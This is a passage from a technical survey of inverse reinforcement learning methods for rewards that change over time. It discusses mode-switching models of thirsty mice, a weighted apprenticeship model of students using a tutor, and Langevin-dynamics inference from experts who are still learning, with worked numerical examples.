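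The method needs more than a hundred runs with a similar time course, so the researchers first selected about 200 similar ones for each group. It also assumes that the mouse always plans as if its current reward will never change. An animal that anticipates its own thirst would behave differently. For example, if the cart's expert knew that $q/r$ was about to change from 1 to 4, it would cover 65% of the distance, instead of 62%, on the last step before the change. The recovery matrix allows for this because it leaves the costate free.

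### Switching between hidden modes

Other researchers replace the drift with sudden switches between modes, partly because mice seem to alternate between distinct strategies in some experiments. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) gives each mode its own reward. The next mode depends only on the present one, not on how long the animal has been searching or when it last drank.

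*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds some of this memory. In its model, SWIRL, the chance of switching between modes depends on the animal's position, and the reward can depend on its previous position as well as its current one. The learner fits the rewards by expectation-maximisation, with the modes as hidden data. In a simulated grid where water was available only once per visit, only the version with both additions recovered the true rewards accurately.

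SWIRL found modes for water, home and exploration in 238 recordings of the thirsty mice, each 500 steps long, which were not selected for similarity. In the exploration mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the water port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

But the mouse's objective may not have changed at all. If a mouse always wants water when it is thirsty, its objective is fixed in a model whose state includes thirst, but its reward seems to switch in a model that leaves thirst out. The two models may fit the recordings equally well, but only the one that includes thirst predicts an immediate change in behaviour if someone gives the mouse a drink in the middle of a run.

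Adding memory to the reward doesn't always improve the fit. Ke and colleagues found that making the reward depend on the previous behaviour lowered the score on unseen data from mice wandering in an empty arena. They suspect the cause was their preprocessing, which merged repeated behaviours and so distorted the timing.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let a small recurrent neural network learn how much history matters. At each step, the network gives every mode $k$ a weight $f_k$, and the learner combines it with how well that mode explains the action:

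$$P(\text{mode } k) = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the network gives the water mode a weight of 0.7 and the home mode a weight of 0.3, and the mouse takes a turn that has a probability of 0.2 under the water mode and 0.8 under the home mode. The probability of the home mode then rises from 0.3 to 0.63.

On the maze data, this model, PRISM, had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on unseen recordings, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step, the typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move was 52% with PRISM and 48% with SWIRL. The comparison may favour PRISM because its network takes both the current state and the current action as inputs. If the action was also an input during scoring, the network was given the move it was meant to predict. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, PRISM separated the approaching,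 grasping, carrying and idling phases without labels.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) learns recurring patterns of behaviour, then converts their changing weights into a changing reward. The conversion needs a value function that the method can compute only for discrete problems, so the paper checks the recovered rewards only on those problems.

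### Students whose goals evolve

Students change their goals and make many poor choices as they learn. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Evolving Rewards*, Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2026) studied 244 students who used a probability tutor over five semesters. On ten problems, the students chose whether to work alone, work with the tutor or see a worked example.

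The method, HALIDE, cuts each student's record into segments with similar circumstances and groups the segments by the policy that best explains them. It weights each student's choices by how much the student's test score improved, adjusted for the starting score. With a sensitivity of 1, students one standard deviation above and below the average get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The researchers trained the models on past semesters and used them to predict choices in a later semester.

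| Model | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | 94 successful students' records | 67% |
| Segments with different rewards | the same | 72% |
| Segments with different rewards | all students, equal weights | 70% |
| HALIDE | all students, weighted by improvement | 78% |

The first two rows isolate the benefit of allowing the reward to change, which is about five percentage points. Weighting the students made a larger difference. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only four test semesters, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points. The scores measure how well the models predict choices, so they don't show that the students' goals changed as the model describes.

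### An expert who is still learning

An expert who is still improving can behave exactly like one whose objective is changing. Suppose the cart's true $q/r$ is always 1, but the expert starts by covering only 30% of the remaining distance at each step and gradually improves to 62%. A learner that assumes the expert is optimal infers $q/r = 0.13$ at first, 0.5 when the expert covers half the distance, and finally 1. It would report a growing penalty on distance when only the expert's skill had changed.

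Krishnamurthy and Yin (2020), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use the improvement itself as data. Krishnamurthy presents the method again in the 2025 monograph. Their experts adjust the parameters $\theta$ of their policies by gradient steps,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \varepsilon\,\nabla r_k(\theta_k),$$

where $\nabla r_k$ is a noisy estimate of the slope of the expected total reward $R(\theta)$. Each change in $\theta$ therefore reveals the slope at that point, up to the unknown step size $\varepsilon$. For the cart, $\theta$ is the fraction covered at each step. At 0.3 the slope is 4.7, so an expert with a step size of 0.01 moves to 0.347. An expert who has finished learning reveals only where the slope is zero.

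The learner has its own point $\alpha_k$, which explores the same parameter space. It would like to know the slope at $\alpha_k$, but the expert computes slopes only at $\theta_k$. The learner can't ask for a different point, particularly when the expert is an adversary's radar, one of Krishnamurthy's main examples. The method therefore has to be passive. It uses whatever slopes the expert happens to reveal and gives more weight to those near $\alpha_k$. One version of the update is

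$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \mu\,K_\Delta(\theta_k - \alpha_k)\,\frac{\beta}{2\pi(\alpha_k)}\,\nabla r_k(\theta_k) + \sqrt{\mu}\,n_k.$$

Here $K_\Delta$ is a bell curve of width $\Delta$, $\mu$ is the learner's step size, $\beta = \varepsilon/\mu$, and $n_k$ is random noise that the learner adds. With a width of 0.1, a slope measured 0.1 away counts 61% as much as one measured at the same point, and a slope measured 0.3 away counts about 1% as much. Dividing by $\pi$, the density of the experts' starting points, compensates for regions where experts rarely start.

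The added noise prevents $\alpha$ from settling at a nearby maximum, so $\alpha$ visits each point with a frequency proportional to $e^{\beta R(\alpha)}$. The logarithm of these frequencies therefore gives the reward function up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

The method doesn't need the dynamics or a list of features, but it makes other strong assumptions.

- The experts follow gradient steps, and the learner can observe their parameters, not just their actions.
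- Many experts, or many restarts of one expert, begin at random points that cover the region of interest. The basic method also needs to know the density of these points, though a variant does not.
- The guarantee holds in the limit of small step sizes and a narrow bell curve. Each run has a bounded length, so in this limit an expert barely leaves its starting point.

The last assumption makes the theory a poor match for one student followed over a semester. Its result is also limited to a score for each policy on the present system. The score doesn't separate the penalty for distance from the penalty for effort, so the learner couldn't use it alone to plan for a cart with a stronger motor.

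### Tracking with a constant step size

The learner keeps $\mu$ constant so that it can follow a reward that changes. For example, suppose 1,000 noisy measurements of $q/r$ average 1, and the next 100 average 4. The mean of all 1,100 is 1.27, whereas an estimate that moves 5% of the way towards each new measurement ends at about 3.98. However, that estimate keeps fluctuating, with about as much noise as an average over 39 measurements. A constant step size therefore involves the same trade-off as a window's length.

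Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse a reward that jumps between several functions at random times. The learner doesn't know these functions or how often the jumps occur. If the reward changes much more slowly than the learner adapts, the learner has time to learn each reward before the next jump. If the two speeds are similar, the learner may still be adjusting to one reward when the next arrives, and its path behaves like a random process whose drift changes direction at each jump. If the reward changes much faster than the learner adapts, the learner can follow only an average of the rewards.
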